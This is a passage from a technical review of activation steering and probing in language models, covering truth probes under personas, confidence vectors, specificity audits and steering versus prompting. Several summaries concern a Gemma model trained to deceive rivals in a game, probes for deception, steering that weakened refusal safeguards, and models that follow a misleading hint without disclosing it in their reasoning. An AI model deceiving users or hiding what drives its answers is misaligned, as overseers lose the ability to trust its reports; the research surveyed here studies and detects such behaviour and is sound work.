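| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.982 | 0.201 | 0.000 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.931 | 0.547 | 0.026 | 0.988 |

Gemma 3 27B, the main model in Lampinen and colleagues' study, therefore still had a linear signal for truth while it played these characters, but the honesty direction tracked something other than truth. The compliance scores also strongly support the earlier suspicion that this direction partly represents obedience to instructions.

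*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can track the wrong property. In a simple game, a model is supposed to tell an ally whether a secret value is 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true answer is always the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on those trials can't distinguish the two. When Jayabahu tested such a probe on a Gemma 2 9B model trained to deceive rivals, it ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. The prompt states the secret value, so the successful probe may just read a stored copy of it. Even so, the first probe's reversal doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the true value.

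These results support the view that the flipped directions never represented factuality alone, but they don't prove it. Lampinen and colleagues refitted their direction using nearly the same remedy as the new probe, and it still flipped. A long conversation may have more effect than a one-line persona prompt.

The token at which activations are read may also matter. Von Klinski and colleagues read them at the marker that ends the model's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues read them at "Yes" or "No". In Llama, moving an older truth probe from the last token of a statement to the end-of-turn marker raised its score under persona prompts from 0.607 to 0.898. Running the new probe on the chakras conversation would be a useful next test.

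Playing a role doesn't always shift a truth direction. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They then scored false claims those people would have believed, for example that light travels through an invisible aether. The prompts changed what the model said, but its truth representation changed little. Role-play alone therefore can't explain why Gemma's factuality scores flipped.

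### Do confidence directions change too?

Lampinen and colleagues studied factuality and ethics, not confidence or caution. A doubt vector could also reverse during a conversation, making the model sound more cautious in the first message and more certain in the twentieth, but this is only an inference.

Tran comes closest to testing this, though without steering. Asking Qwen 2.5 7B to answer again lowered its stated confidence by an average of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Tran's correctness probe gave higher readings when the model repeated a wrong answer. When the user argued for a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC for correctness fell from 0.85 to 0.65, while that of stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.73. The exact pattern varied between models.

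Steering experiments suggest that a direction's effect is more stable within a single answer. *VERS* (2026) tested a vector that reduces expressed doubt, adding it at about 36 paragraph breaks in each long answer. Its effect did not fade by the end, and random vectors of the same length had little effect. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, subtracting a confidence direction lengthened the rest of the response by 2,511 tokens when steering began at an answer proposed midway through the working, but by only 370 when it began at the final proposed answer. The response got longer in both cases, and the smaller increase makes sense because the model was already close to finishing.

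Some directions remain readable over several turns. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models. After the first turn and up to the tenth, the probes still separated high from low states in nearly every case, although the interest and impulsivity probes became slightly less sensitive.

Steering can also fail during a conversation even when the direction's meaning stays the same. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept fell from 36% to 10% over 20 turns with contrastive activation addition, because the replies fell into repetition loops. A test of whether a direction's effect has reversed would therefore need to measure fluency separately from whether the trait moved the right way. None of these studies steers doubt both before and after a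 conversation that changes the model's role.

### Stability across training

Training can also change a direction. In *A Timeline and Analysis for Representation Plasticity in Large Language Models*, an early study, Kannan (2024) extracted honesty vectors at nine points while fine-tuning GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium on trivia. Kannan used each vector to modify the training loss rather than adding it during generation. In both models, scores on 100 questions peaked with the third and eighth vectors. For GPT-2 Small, those peaks were 0.466 and 0.579, compared with 0.202 without a vector.

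Kannan interprets the peaks as critical periods for steering, but the evidence is weak. Pairwise tests distinguished each peak from only two to four of the other eight points. Kannan intended answers such as "I don't know" to receive full marks, but the published code would recognise one only if it contained every phrase on a list, in order. The scores also measure performance after an intervention, so they don't show how much the honesty vector changed.

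*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour across the public training checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humour developed much more slowly. The earliest vectors could still steer the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3. A low cosine similarity therefore doesn't prove that an old vector has stopped working.

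Honesty and confidence may be either more stable or less stable than those traits. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that truthfulness directions stayed very similar when base models became chat models, while refusal directions changed. Miao and Ungar's confidence vectors also carried over from base models, though only weakly in Mistral. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) reports a preliminary finding that the stage of post-training affected how well honesty steering worked in seven OLMo-3 models.

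How much the direction changes also depends on the type of fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues refitted their truth probe after training Llama 3.3 70B in different ways. Simple training on a historical character's answers left the direction close to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 in one comparison and about 0.97 in another. The similarity fell to 0.40 after more intensive character training and to about 0.58 after training that made the model broadly misaligned.

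However, refitted probes can differ even if the model hasn't changed. Jayabahu used 14 system prompts with the same Llama 3.1 8B model and refitted a truth probe for each, using only the trials with an ally. On trials with a rival, the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe fitted under another prompt scored at least 0.875 on all 14. After a model update, engineers should therefore compare the old vector with a new one and also test the old vector's effect.

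## Whether a steering vector changes only the trait it is named for

A steering vector that has the same effect across conversations and model versions can still change more than the trait it is named for. Researchers often test for this by comparing the vector with random ones. Ji and colleagues' doubt feature barely beat random vectors on one dataset, and the ambiguity directions beat them only inconsistently. Three audits from 2026 used stricter comparisons and found problems that comparisons with random vectors would not reveal.

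### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three kinds:

- **General:** the model still writes fluently and does as well as before on unrelated tasks.
- **Control:** closely related behaviour that ought to stay the same does so.
- **Robust:** that related behaviour also survives a change in conditions, such as misleading material in the prompt.

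They reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks, and none had tested robust specificity.

One experiment steered four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to follow a text in the prompt when it contradicts what they learned in training. For example, Arkansas won the 1994 US college basketball championship, but if the text says Duke won, the steered model should answer "Duke". This would help a chatbot that answers from documents newer than its training data.

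Goyal and Daumé found the direction by following the same question and altered text with either the text's answer or the remembered answer, then contrasting the activations on the two answers. They also added questions with no text, paired with the remembered answer, so that the vector would not simply suppress memory.

They then tested the models on altered texts, on questions with no text, and on questions with an irrelevant text, such as one about Kentucky's win in 1996. In the last two cases, the right answer is still Arkansas. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after steering with difference in means.

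| Model | Altered text | No text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

After steering, the models' answers followed altered texts more often, and their recall without a text stayed about the same. Scores on a general exam and a set of mathematics problems changed by at most 7 points. But when the text was irrelevant, accuracy fell by 10–25 points in every model with each of the five steering methods Goyal and Daumé tried.

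This may be because every text in the training examples contained the answer that the vector was meant to favour. The vector may therefore encode "take a name from the text", whether or not the text answers the question. The added control examples couldn't correct this because they had no text to copy from.

The drop in accuracy doesn't show how often the models repeated the irrelevant name, because Goyal and Daumé counted an answer as right only if it matched the remembered one. They would have marked both "The text doesn't cover 1994" and "Kentucky" wrong, though the two replies differ greatly in epistemic style. They also compared steered models only with unsteered ones, and a random vector might make a model easier to distract too. They chose the steering strength to balance the target behaviour against the control behaviour, which probably makes the results for questions with no text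 look too good.

Their other experiment, on models that refuse harmless requests, found that steering weakened the models' safeguards.

### When a vector encodes the answer label

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, examined a vector that seemed to correct a flaw in a model's logic. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, had to say whether one statement follows from another ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). It nearly always answered "entailment" and detected none of 4,957 contradictions. For example, it accepted that if Alice is a friend of Bob, Bob is a friend of Alice, but also that if Alice is married to Bob, Alice is married to Alice.

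Yuan and Vlachos gave the model worked examples so that it would get some contradiction questions right. They then subtracted the mean activation for wrong answers from the mean for right ones. On these questions, the model is right when it writes "contradiction" and wrong when it writes "entailment", so right and wrong answers also differ in which word the model writes. They call this the label–outcome confound.

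Two dimensions are again enough to show the effect. Suppose the first number measures how much conflict the model detects between the statements, and the second how strongly it leans towards writing "contradiction", with negative values for "entailment". If right answers average (2, 4) and wrong ones (1, −4), the vector is

v = (2, 4) − (1, −4) = (1, 8)

and consists mostly of the label. Now take an entailment question that the model gets right, with an activation of (−2, −3). Adding half the vector moves it to (−1.5, 1). The model still detects no conflict, but it now writes "contradiction". Half of a pure conflict vector, (1, 0), would have moved the activation to (−1.5, −3) and left the answer alone.

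The cross-rule transfer test checks for this error by applying the vector to related questions that use the same labels and that the model already answers correctly. If the vector improves reasoning, those answers should stay correct. Instead, Llama's accuracy on 500 entailment questions fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and all 298 errors were false contradictions. Trivia questions would not have revealed this, because they don't call for either label.

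Other results support the same explanation. Steering only at the final label produced the full improvement on contradictions, while steering only during the written reasoning before it produced none. On three other sets of reasoning questions, Yuan and Vlachos matched the accuracy of steering by adding a constant to the label's score, without any vector. In one of these sets, steering changed every answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", which corrected 50 answers and made 50 wrong, so accuracy stayed at 50%.

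The vector had looked harmless because Yuan and Vlachos at first applied it only to the types of question the model failed. With that restriction, the vector and the constant both scored 100% with no side effects, so the clean result came from choosing which types of question to intervene on.

The evidence for the transfer test comes mainly from one small model, because the other model Yuan and Vlachos tried was not accurate enough before steering. The effect of steering strength is also unclear. They write that no strength repaired the contradictions without harming the entailments, but their table lists perfect accuracy on the original test at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0. Accuracy falls only at 1.5, the strength they chose for the audit, so weaker steering might have done less harm.

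Swapping the labels can also reveal the confound. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. Unsteered models adopted the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them.

### Comparing a vector with its rival

A vector can also encode a broader category than its name implies. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built one vector for Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule behind it, and one for act utilitarianism, which judges an act by its effect on welfare. Each vector is the difference between an instruction to apply the framework and a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons. Because the neutral instruction doesn't call for any ethical framework, the vector can encode the use of ethical frameworks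 in general as well as the one it is named for.

Xu and Sun's competing-target test compares a vector with one built the same way for a rival. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework. If K is the Kantian score and U the utilitarian score, then

specificity = ½ × {[K(v_K) − K(v_U)] + [U(v_U) − U(v_K)]}

where K(v_U), for example, is the Kantian score when the model is under the utilitarian vector.

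Suppose unsteered answers score 0.50 for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. The Kantian vector changes the scores to 0.62 for Kantian and 0.59 for utilitarian reasoning, and the utilitarian vector changes them to 0.60 and 0.61. Each vector raises its own score by at least 0.11, but the other vector raises that score almost as much. Specificity, the difference between the two increases, is only 0.02, which is below the 1/12 (about 0.083) that Xu and Sun set in advance as the smallest useful value.

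One study tested steering vectors for two frameworks on 32 moral dilemmas, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Naming or defining a framework in the prompt separated the two frameworks by 0.81–0.99 points, while the vectors separated them by 0.001–0.021 points. Between 5% and 33% of the answers were word-for-word identical under the two vectors.

The activations help explain this. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85–0.90, and the part that distinguishes them made up only 5–8% of their squared length. Most of the rest closely matched the effect of telling the model to apply an ethical framework without naming one.

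Xu and Sun also built a pair of vectors, for optimistic and pessimistic tones, that passed the test. The two had a cosine similarity of only 0.2–0.5, and at twice their natural length they reached a specificity of 0.22–0.28 in all three models.

The result for ethical frameworks applies most clearly to moderate steering, because the main experiment used vectors at no more than half their natural length. At larger strengths, a few pairs passed the 1/12 mark in one model, OLMo 3 7B, though some of them also damaged the text. The scores are also uncertain, because a second judge model's scores for Kantian reasoning correlated only weakly with the first's (0.22–0.34), although they also put the vectors below the mark.

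A random vector can't stand in for the rival because it doesn't encode a request for any framework. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* illustrates the difference with vectors for simple word tasks. In Qwen, the target vector had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction of the same length. But three directions built from structured contrasts had larger effects than the target, from 0.612 to 0.665. In Llama, the target vector's effect was 0.824, and no comparison direction exceeded 0.085. Specificity therefore varies between models.

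### Controls for a caution vector

None of the three audits steered caution, so the following analysis considers how their tests would apply to it. A vector that makes a model hedge more might encode doubt or something that often accompanies doubt. The table lists the main alternatives and how to test for them.

| Alternative | Control | Expected result if the vector encodes doubt |
|---|---|---|
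| General disturbance | Many random vectors that disturb unrelated text equally | It adds far more hedging than they do |
| Answer length | A vector from long and short answers that sound equally sure | It adds more hedging per claim than the length vector |
| Politeness | A vector from polite and blunt answers that sound equally sure | It adds more hedging and less politeness than the politeness vector |
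| Refusal | A vector from refused and answered requests | It adds hedges to answers without adding refusals |
| A preferred label or number | A question about the chance of being *wrong* | The stated chance of being wrong rises |
| Doubt about everything | Easy questions that the model reliably gets right | Nearly all answers stay plain |

Comparing a steering vector with **random vectors** mainly rules out general disturbance to the model as the cause of its effect. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) studied a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with mistaken users. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model to different degrees, so they adjusted each random vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as the real one did. None of the 320 random vectors matched the real one's effect, but on average they had 26.5% of it. Directions with a cosine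 similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect. Many directions can therefore have larger effects than random vectors, including some that might encode a neighbouring trait.

A single random vector is not enough as a control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the one random direction tested changed the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. Shuffling the labels of the training examples doesn't guarantee a neutral control either. When Luo and colleagues randomly swapped the two sides of their contrastive pairs, a quarter of the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original vector.

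Comparing a steering vector with vectors for rival traits is a stricter test than comparing it with random vectors. Suppose a doubt vector raises a hedging score from 0.20 to 0.50, random vectors raise it to 0.23, and a politeness vector raises it to 0.45. The doubt vector's advantage is 0.27 over random vectors but only 0.05 over the politeness vector. Subtracting the activations for confident texts from those for cautious texts removes whatever the two sets share, which avoids part of the problem with Xu and Sun's neutral instruction. But if the cautious texts are also more polite, politeness remains in the vector.

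Experiments should control for length separately, because a longer answer has more room for hedges. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, steering towards confidence, starting from an answer proposed midway through the reasoning, shortened responses by an average of 1,323 tokens. The confident and cautious texts used to train a vector can also differ in length. Zhang and colleagues asked for compact reasoning in the confident style and for added phrases such as "the best-supported choice is" in the cautious one. Very short answers make such differences easier to exclude. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* used answers that were typically a few tokens long and checked with a language model that none contained hedging words, so its confidence vector can't simply encode hedges in the answers.

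When testing a refusal vector, researchers should count hedged answers, abstentions and refusals separately. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tested a steering direction meant to make a model decline questions that a picture doesn't answer. Steering produced more refusals that cited the missing evidence, as intended, but it also produced more generic refusals and turned some refusals into answers.

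Testing on easy questions shows whether the doubt a vector adds is warranted. Such a test can follow the design of Luo and colleagues' study, which presented each fact twice, once with a user who had it wrong and once with a user who had it right. Across two models and two scoring methods, the vector improved results for mistaken users in all four combinations but worsened them for correct users in three. It seems to have made the models more likely to disagree with users, whether or not they were right. However, the result depended partly on the measure. When people rated free-form answers from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the vector raised the share with the correct fact by 17 percentage points for mistaken users and did not lower it for correct ones.

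A caution vector needs a similar pair of tests, one on questions the model usually gets wrong and one on questions it reliably gets right. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses a score from signal-detection theory that could combine them. Applied to hedging, it would be

d′ = z(share of wrong answers hedged) − z(share of right answers hedged)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Suppose steering raises hedging on wrong answers from 50% to 84%, but also raises it on right answers from 16% to 50%. Then d′ is about 1 both before and after. The model hedges more readily but is no better at telling which answers need it.

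A vector that encodes only doubt could still fail this test, because a fixed vector pushes every answer the same way and would add hedges where none belong. Methods that choose where to steer can do better, but Yuan and Vlachos's result is a reason for caution about them. Ji and colleagues steer only when a detector flags an answer, which could hide the vector's side effects on unflagged answers. Testing the same vector with and without the detector would separate the vector's effects from the detector's.

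Testing for robust specificity requires harder versions of the easy questions. A researcher could put an irrelevant paragraph before a question about how many sides a triangle has, or have a user insist that the answer is four. A model steered towards caution should still answer three without hedging.

### Removing what a vector shares with another trait

One way to address these problems is to subtract the part of a vector that lies along a control direction, such as politeness or refusal, as Kumaran did to separate ratings from token probabilities. In the earlier example of a doubt vector that also contained some formality, v was (3, 1). Subtracting the part along the formality direction, (0, 1), leaves (3, 0), which is pure doubt.

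This works only if the control direction is accurate. Suppose the formal texts were also somewhat doubtful, so that the estimated formality direction is proportional to (1, 3). Removing it from (3, 1) leaves (2.4, −0.8). The corrected vector adds less doubt than the original and now makes the text less formal.

When researchers subtract several control directions, they must first make them perpendicular to one another, or they may subtract a shared part more than once. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) makes them perpendicular separately at each layer, because the directions rotate between layers.

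A steering vector can be corrected without losing much of its intended effect. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) removed the parts of a vector that disrupt the model's attention and kept more than 95% of the effect of ordinary steering. The removed parts were only a small fraction of the vector's length.

But making two directions perpendicular doesn't make their effects independent. When Lim and colleagues removed the safety-refusal direction from their abstention vector, its side effect on refusals weakened in two of three models but didn't disappear in any. One of the five methods Goyal and Daumé tested also projects out a control direction, yet accuracy with irrelevant texts still fell by 10–22 points, about as much as with plain difference in means. Later layers can still turn what remains of the vector into the unwanted behaviour, so a corrected vector needs the same behavioural tests as the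 original.

Xu and Sun tried a related correction, steering along only the part of the vectors that distinguishes the two ethical frameworks. At its natural length, this part separated the frameworks about a tenth as well as prompting did, and no better than a random direction did. At higher strengths, it achieved between a quarter and four-tenths of the effect of prompting without much damage to the text, while a random direction of similar length achieved at most an eighth. The correction therefore made the vectors more specific, but stronger steering made the answers less coherent and less accurate before it could match prompting.

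## When steering works, when it fails, and how it compares with prompting

A vector can pass every specificity test on average and still fail on individual questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure how much its effect varies from one question to the next. They applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 sets of two-option questions about traits such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each question, they measured how strongly the model leaned towards the option that shows the trait:

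lean = logit(option with the trait) − logit(other option)

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Tan and colleagues steered at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and calculated the slope of the lean against the strength. If the lean rises from 1 without steering to 3 at α = 1, the slope is about 2. If it instead falls to 0.5, the slope is about −0.5, so the vector has made the trait less likely on that question.

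The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets nearly half were negative, meaning that the vector steered the model the wrong way on those questions. A vector with no real effect would also do this on about half of the questions by chance. But in some datasets the slopes formed two separate clusters, one of them below zero, which suggests that the vector had opposite effects on different questions.

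The answer format explains part of the variation. The answer showing the trait was option A in half of the training questions and option B in the other half, which should have cancelled the letter out of the vector. Some vectors still worked better when that answer was at A and others when it was at B, so balancing the labels is not enough to remove their influence.

Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Datasets that were easy to steer without these instructions tended to be easy to steer with them (a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), although steering had a weaker effect on average. Vectors transferred best between prompts that already produced similar behaviour in the unsteered model. This is a problem for steering, since people mostly want it for behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

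### Predicting failure from the training examples

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the examples used to build the vectors. They tested 36 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat, and steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes two predictors of reliability in more detail.

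**Directional agreement** measures whether the training pairs point the same way. Each pair i gives its own difference in activations, dᵢ, and the steering vector v is the average of these differences:

agreement = average of cos(dᵢ, v)

Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) are just as long, but most of their length cancels out when they are averaged. The result is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with each difference, so the vector describes neither pair well.

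**Separability** measures whether examples with and without the trait overlap along the vector. If m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two groups along it, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations, then

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

If examples with the trait have an average position of 1 along the vector and examples without it average −1, standard deviations of 0.5 give a d′ of 4, and the two groups have almost no overlap. Standard deviations of 2 give a d′ of 1. At a d′ of 1, if positions are normally distributed, a random example with the trait lies further along the vector than a random one without it only 76% of the time.

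Both measures had statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect of steering and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way. A typical pair's difference was about twice as long as v in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, these ratios would correspond to an agreement of about 0.5 and below 0.25, respectively.

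However, high agreement doesn't guarantee a reliable vector. Braun's thesis compares seven prompt formats, some of which add worked examples or instructions to show or avoid the trait. Vectors built from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they worked about equally well, and 29–43% of questions still moved the wrong way. The formats with instructions or examples produced much higher agreement without making steering clearly more reliable. Agreement probably rises because every pair then contains the same two instructions, so all the differences include the instructions' effect on the model. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of reliability for vectors built this way, including the 2023 honesty direction and Miao and Ungar's confidence vector.

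Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had a judge model score whole answers. The size of the gap between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation (−0.045) with how strongly the steered answers showed the trait. This doesn't directly contradict Braun, because Bas and Novak did not divide the gap by the spread within each group, and groups with distant averages can still overlap. But it does mean that a large gap between cautious and confident examples doesn't indicate that the vector will work.

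### Predicting failure from what a layer can express

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses a different predictor, linear accessibility, which requires no training. Billa applies the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores, to the activations at earlier layers (a technique known as the logit lens) and checks which token comes out on top:

A(layer) = share of prompts for which the top token at that layer is the right answer

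If the prompts ask for capitals and the activations at layer 20 already give the right city for 30 of 100 prompts, A is 0.3 at that layer.

Billa measured A for 24 concepts in five models of up to 8 billion parameters, then steered along difference-in-means vectors. A concept's peak A across the layers correlated with the largest increase in the target token's probability (rank correlation 0.86–0.91). The concept of which continent a place belongs to had a peak A of about 0.7, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, peak A was below 0.05 and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

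Concepts with almost no accessibility and almost no steering effect account for part of these correlations. Among concepts with a peak above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B, but 0.84–0.93 in the other three models. Gender was one exception. It had a peak of 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by just 0.012. Billa points out that the probability was already about 0.4, but this can't fully explain the small increase, since the probability could still have risen much further.

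The measure can also help choose a layer. Billa tried to make Gemma 2 2B answer "Paris" where it would normally answer "London". Steering at the middle layer, 13 of 26, did nothing, while steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris". Trained probes would not have revealed this difference, because they classified the concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect.

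Linear accessibility is harder to apply to hedging because hedging has no single right token. Billa suggests adding up the probabilities of all suitable tokens but leaves this for future work. Even if this approach works, it may favour late layers, where a vector can directly raise the probability of "perhaps". The model would then hedge more without any change in the processing that normally leads it to hedge.

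### Which traits respond

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), Fan, Cheng and colleagues generated 1.4 million steered answers from three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. The 150 traits they steered towards include frequent hedging words, no hedging words, assertive phrasing and explicit disclaimers of uncertainty. A judge model labelled each answer as too weakly steered (the trait is missing), successful (the trait is present and the answer makes sense) or too strongly steered (the answer no longer makes sense).

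The researchers published success rates only for groups of traits, so the rates for hedging and assertiveness are unknown. Both belong to a group of 50 traits that concern tone and how an answer is put together. Steering succeeded in 21–30% of attempts for this group with difference in means, and in 13–30% with probe weights. It succeeded less often for formatting traits, at 7–15%. These rates cover every strength the researchers tried, including many that were far too weak or too strong, so a well-chosen strength would do better.

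The judge counts hedging as a success if the answer hedges and still makes sense, so "Paris might be the capital of France" would count even though the fact is not in doubt.

The range of strengths that works varies by trait and, to a lesser degree, by prompt. Fan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the first six tokens of an answer, by comparing the activations with and without steering. On traits not seen in training, its F1 score for difference in means, averaged over the three outcomes, was about 0.7 out of 1. It was best at detecting steering that was too strong. Using the classifier to choose which strengths to try found about 98% of the successes that an exhaustive search found, while generating only 11% as much text. This search still allowed up to 20 full attempts per prompt, each checked by a judge, so it is better suited to tuning a vector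 in advance than to a live conversation.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 writing styles on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Formal tone, informal tone, bullet points and capitals for emphasis were among the ten easiest styles in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and conditional expressions ("if... then") were among the ten hardest. Fan and colleagues got poor results for formatting, but many of their formatting traits were exact, such as a list of exactly three points, and a general push towards lists would often miss such a target.

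### Moving vectors between tasks

Subbiah and colleagues built and tuned their vectors on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, then used them on summaries and emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries, while the style of a tweet became stronger. The scoring may explain some of these changes, because the researchers used a different judge model and scale for the new tasks. Still, an engineer who tunes a doubt vector on trivia questions can't assume the same strength will suit a summary of a medical paper.

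In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) report results that are more encouraging about the vector itself, but not about its effect. They placed a misleading hint in multiple-choice questions, such as a Stanford professor's opinion favouring a wrong answer, and steered the models to mention the hint in their written reasoning. A model that follows a hint without mentioning it gives a misleading account of how it reached its answer.

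Steering did almost nothing in Gemma 3 4B and had a small, inconsistent effect in Qwen 3.5 9B. In Gemma 3 12B, the largest model tested, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned the professor by 0.26 on MMLU, but only by 0.10 on BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks) and 0.06 on GPQA (expert-level science questions). On GPQA, the average increase across four kinds of hint was 0.07.

The size of the effect depended far more on the test questions than on the source of the vector. A vector made from one dataset or hint worked about as well on a different one as a vector made specifically for it. On MMLU, four ways of building the vector, including one that never named a specific hint, all gave increases between 0.24 and 0.28.

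Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether steering made the model follow the hint more often. On MMLU, the share of answers that matched the hint rose only from 32% to 35%. Among those answers, the share that failed to mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%. But judging by the published figures, mentions rose about as much in the other answers, from about 59% to 86%. The vector seems to make the model more likely to mention the hint whether or not it follows it, much as a fixed doubt vector adds hedges to both right and wrong answers. Steering also reduced accuracy on MMLU by 7 points and made slightly more of the reasoning repetitive or incoherent.

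### Combining vectors

An engineer might want a chatbot to be cautious and friendly at once, which means adding two vectors. Subbiah and colleagues compared five ways of doing this. The table shows how many points the average trait score dropped compared with steering for one style at a time, and how coherent the answers were. Trait and coherence scores both run from 0 to 100, and the researchers treat coherence below 75 as a problem.

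| Method | Qwen: points lost | Qwen: coherence | Llama: points lost | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the vectors perpendicular, then add them | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add them at different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average them at their tuned strengths | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Scale to length 1 and average, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Scale to length 1 and average, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

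Every method weakened the traits, and only the last two kept the answers coherent in both models. Making the vectors perpendicular did not solve the problem, which fits the earlier evidence that perpendicular directions can still interfere with each other's effects.

With four vectors, most methods left little or no sign of the intended styles. For the last two methods, averaging the vectors explains some of this. The average of n perpendicular vectors of length 1, multiplied by α, has length α/√n and pushes each trait by only α/n. Going from two vectors to four therefore halves the push on each trait and shortens the combined vector by 29%. This would also explain why coherence improved as the researchers added traits. A larger α would restore the push, but engineers would have to retune it for each number of traits.

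### Steering or prompting?

The simplest alternative to a caution vector is to tell the model to be cautious. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared the two approaches on Gemma 2 models, and prompting beat every steering method tested. But many of its target concepts were very narrow, so Fan and colleagues chose not to reuse them, citing "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems" as an example. Results from an October 2026 evaluation suite also favoured prompting, and no activation method beat it on the trade-off between effect and side effects.

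Bas and Novak's comparison covers broader traits and uses simple prompts of the form "You are [persona description]". The table shows average trait scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as agreeableness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Types of person, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
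| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did slightly better on general dispositions and much worse on roles that require specific knowledge. Caution is closer to a disposition, so a caution vector might match a prompt on trait scores alone. But steering had severe side effects. Steered answers averaged 44 for relevance to the question and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted ones. If these averages include the highest strengths tested, at which the text became incoherent, they overstate the side effects of a well-tuned vector.

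The comparisons in earlier sections were more mixed. Prompting and representation engineering each did better on some tests of honesty and hallucination. Miao and Ungar's method, which used labelled questions, beat SteerConf at calibration, but prompting was far better at separating Kantian from utilitarian reasoning.

There are still some situations in which steering may be the better choice:

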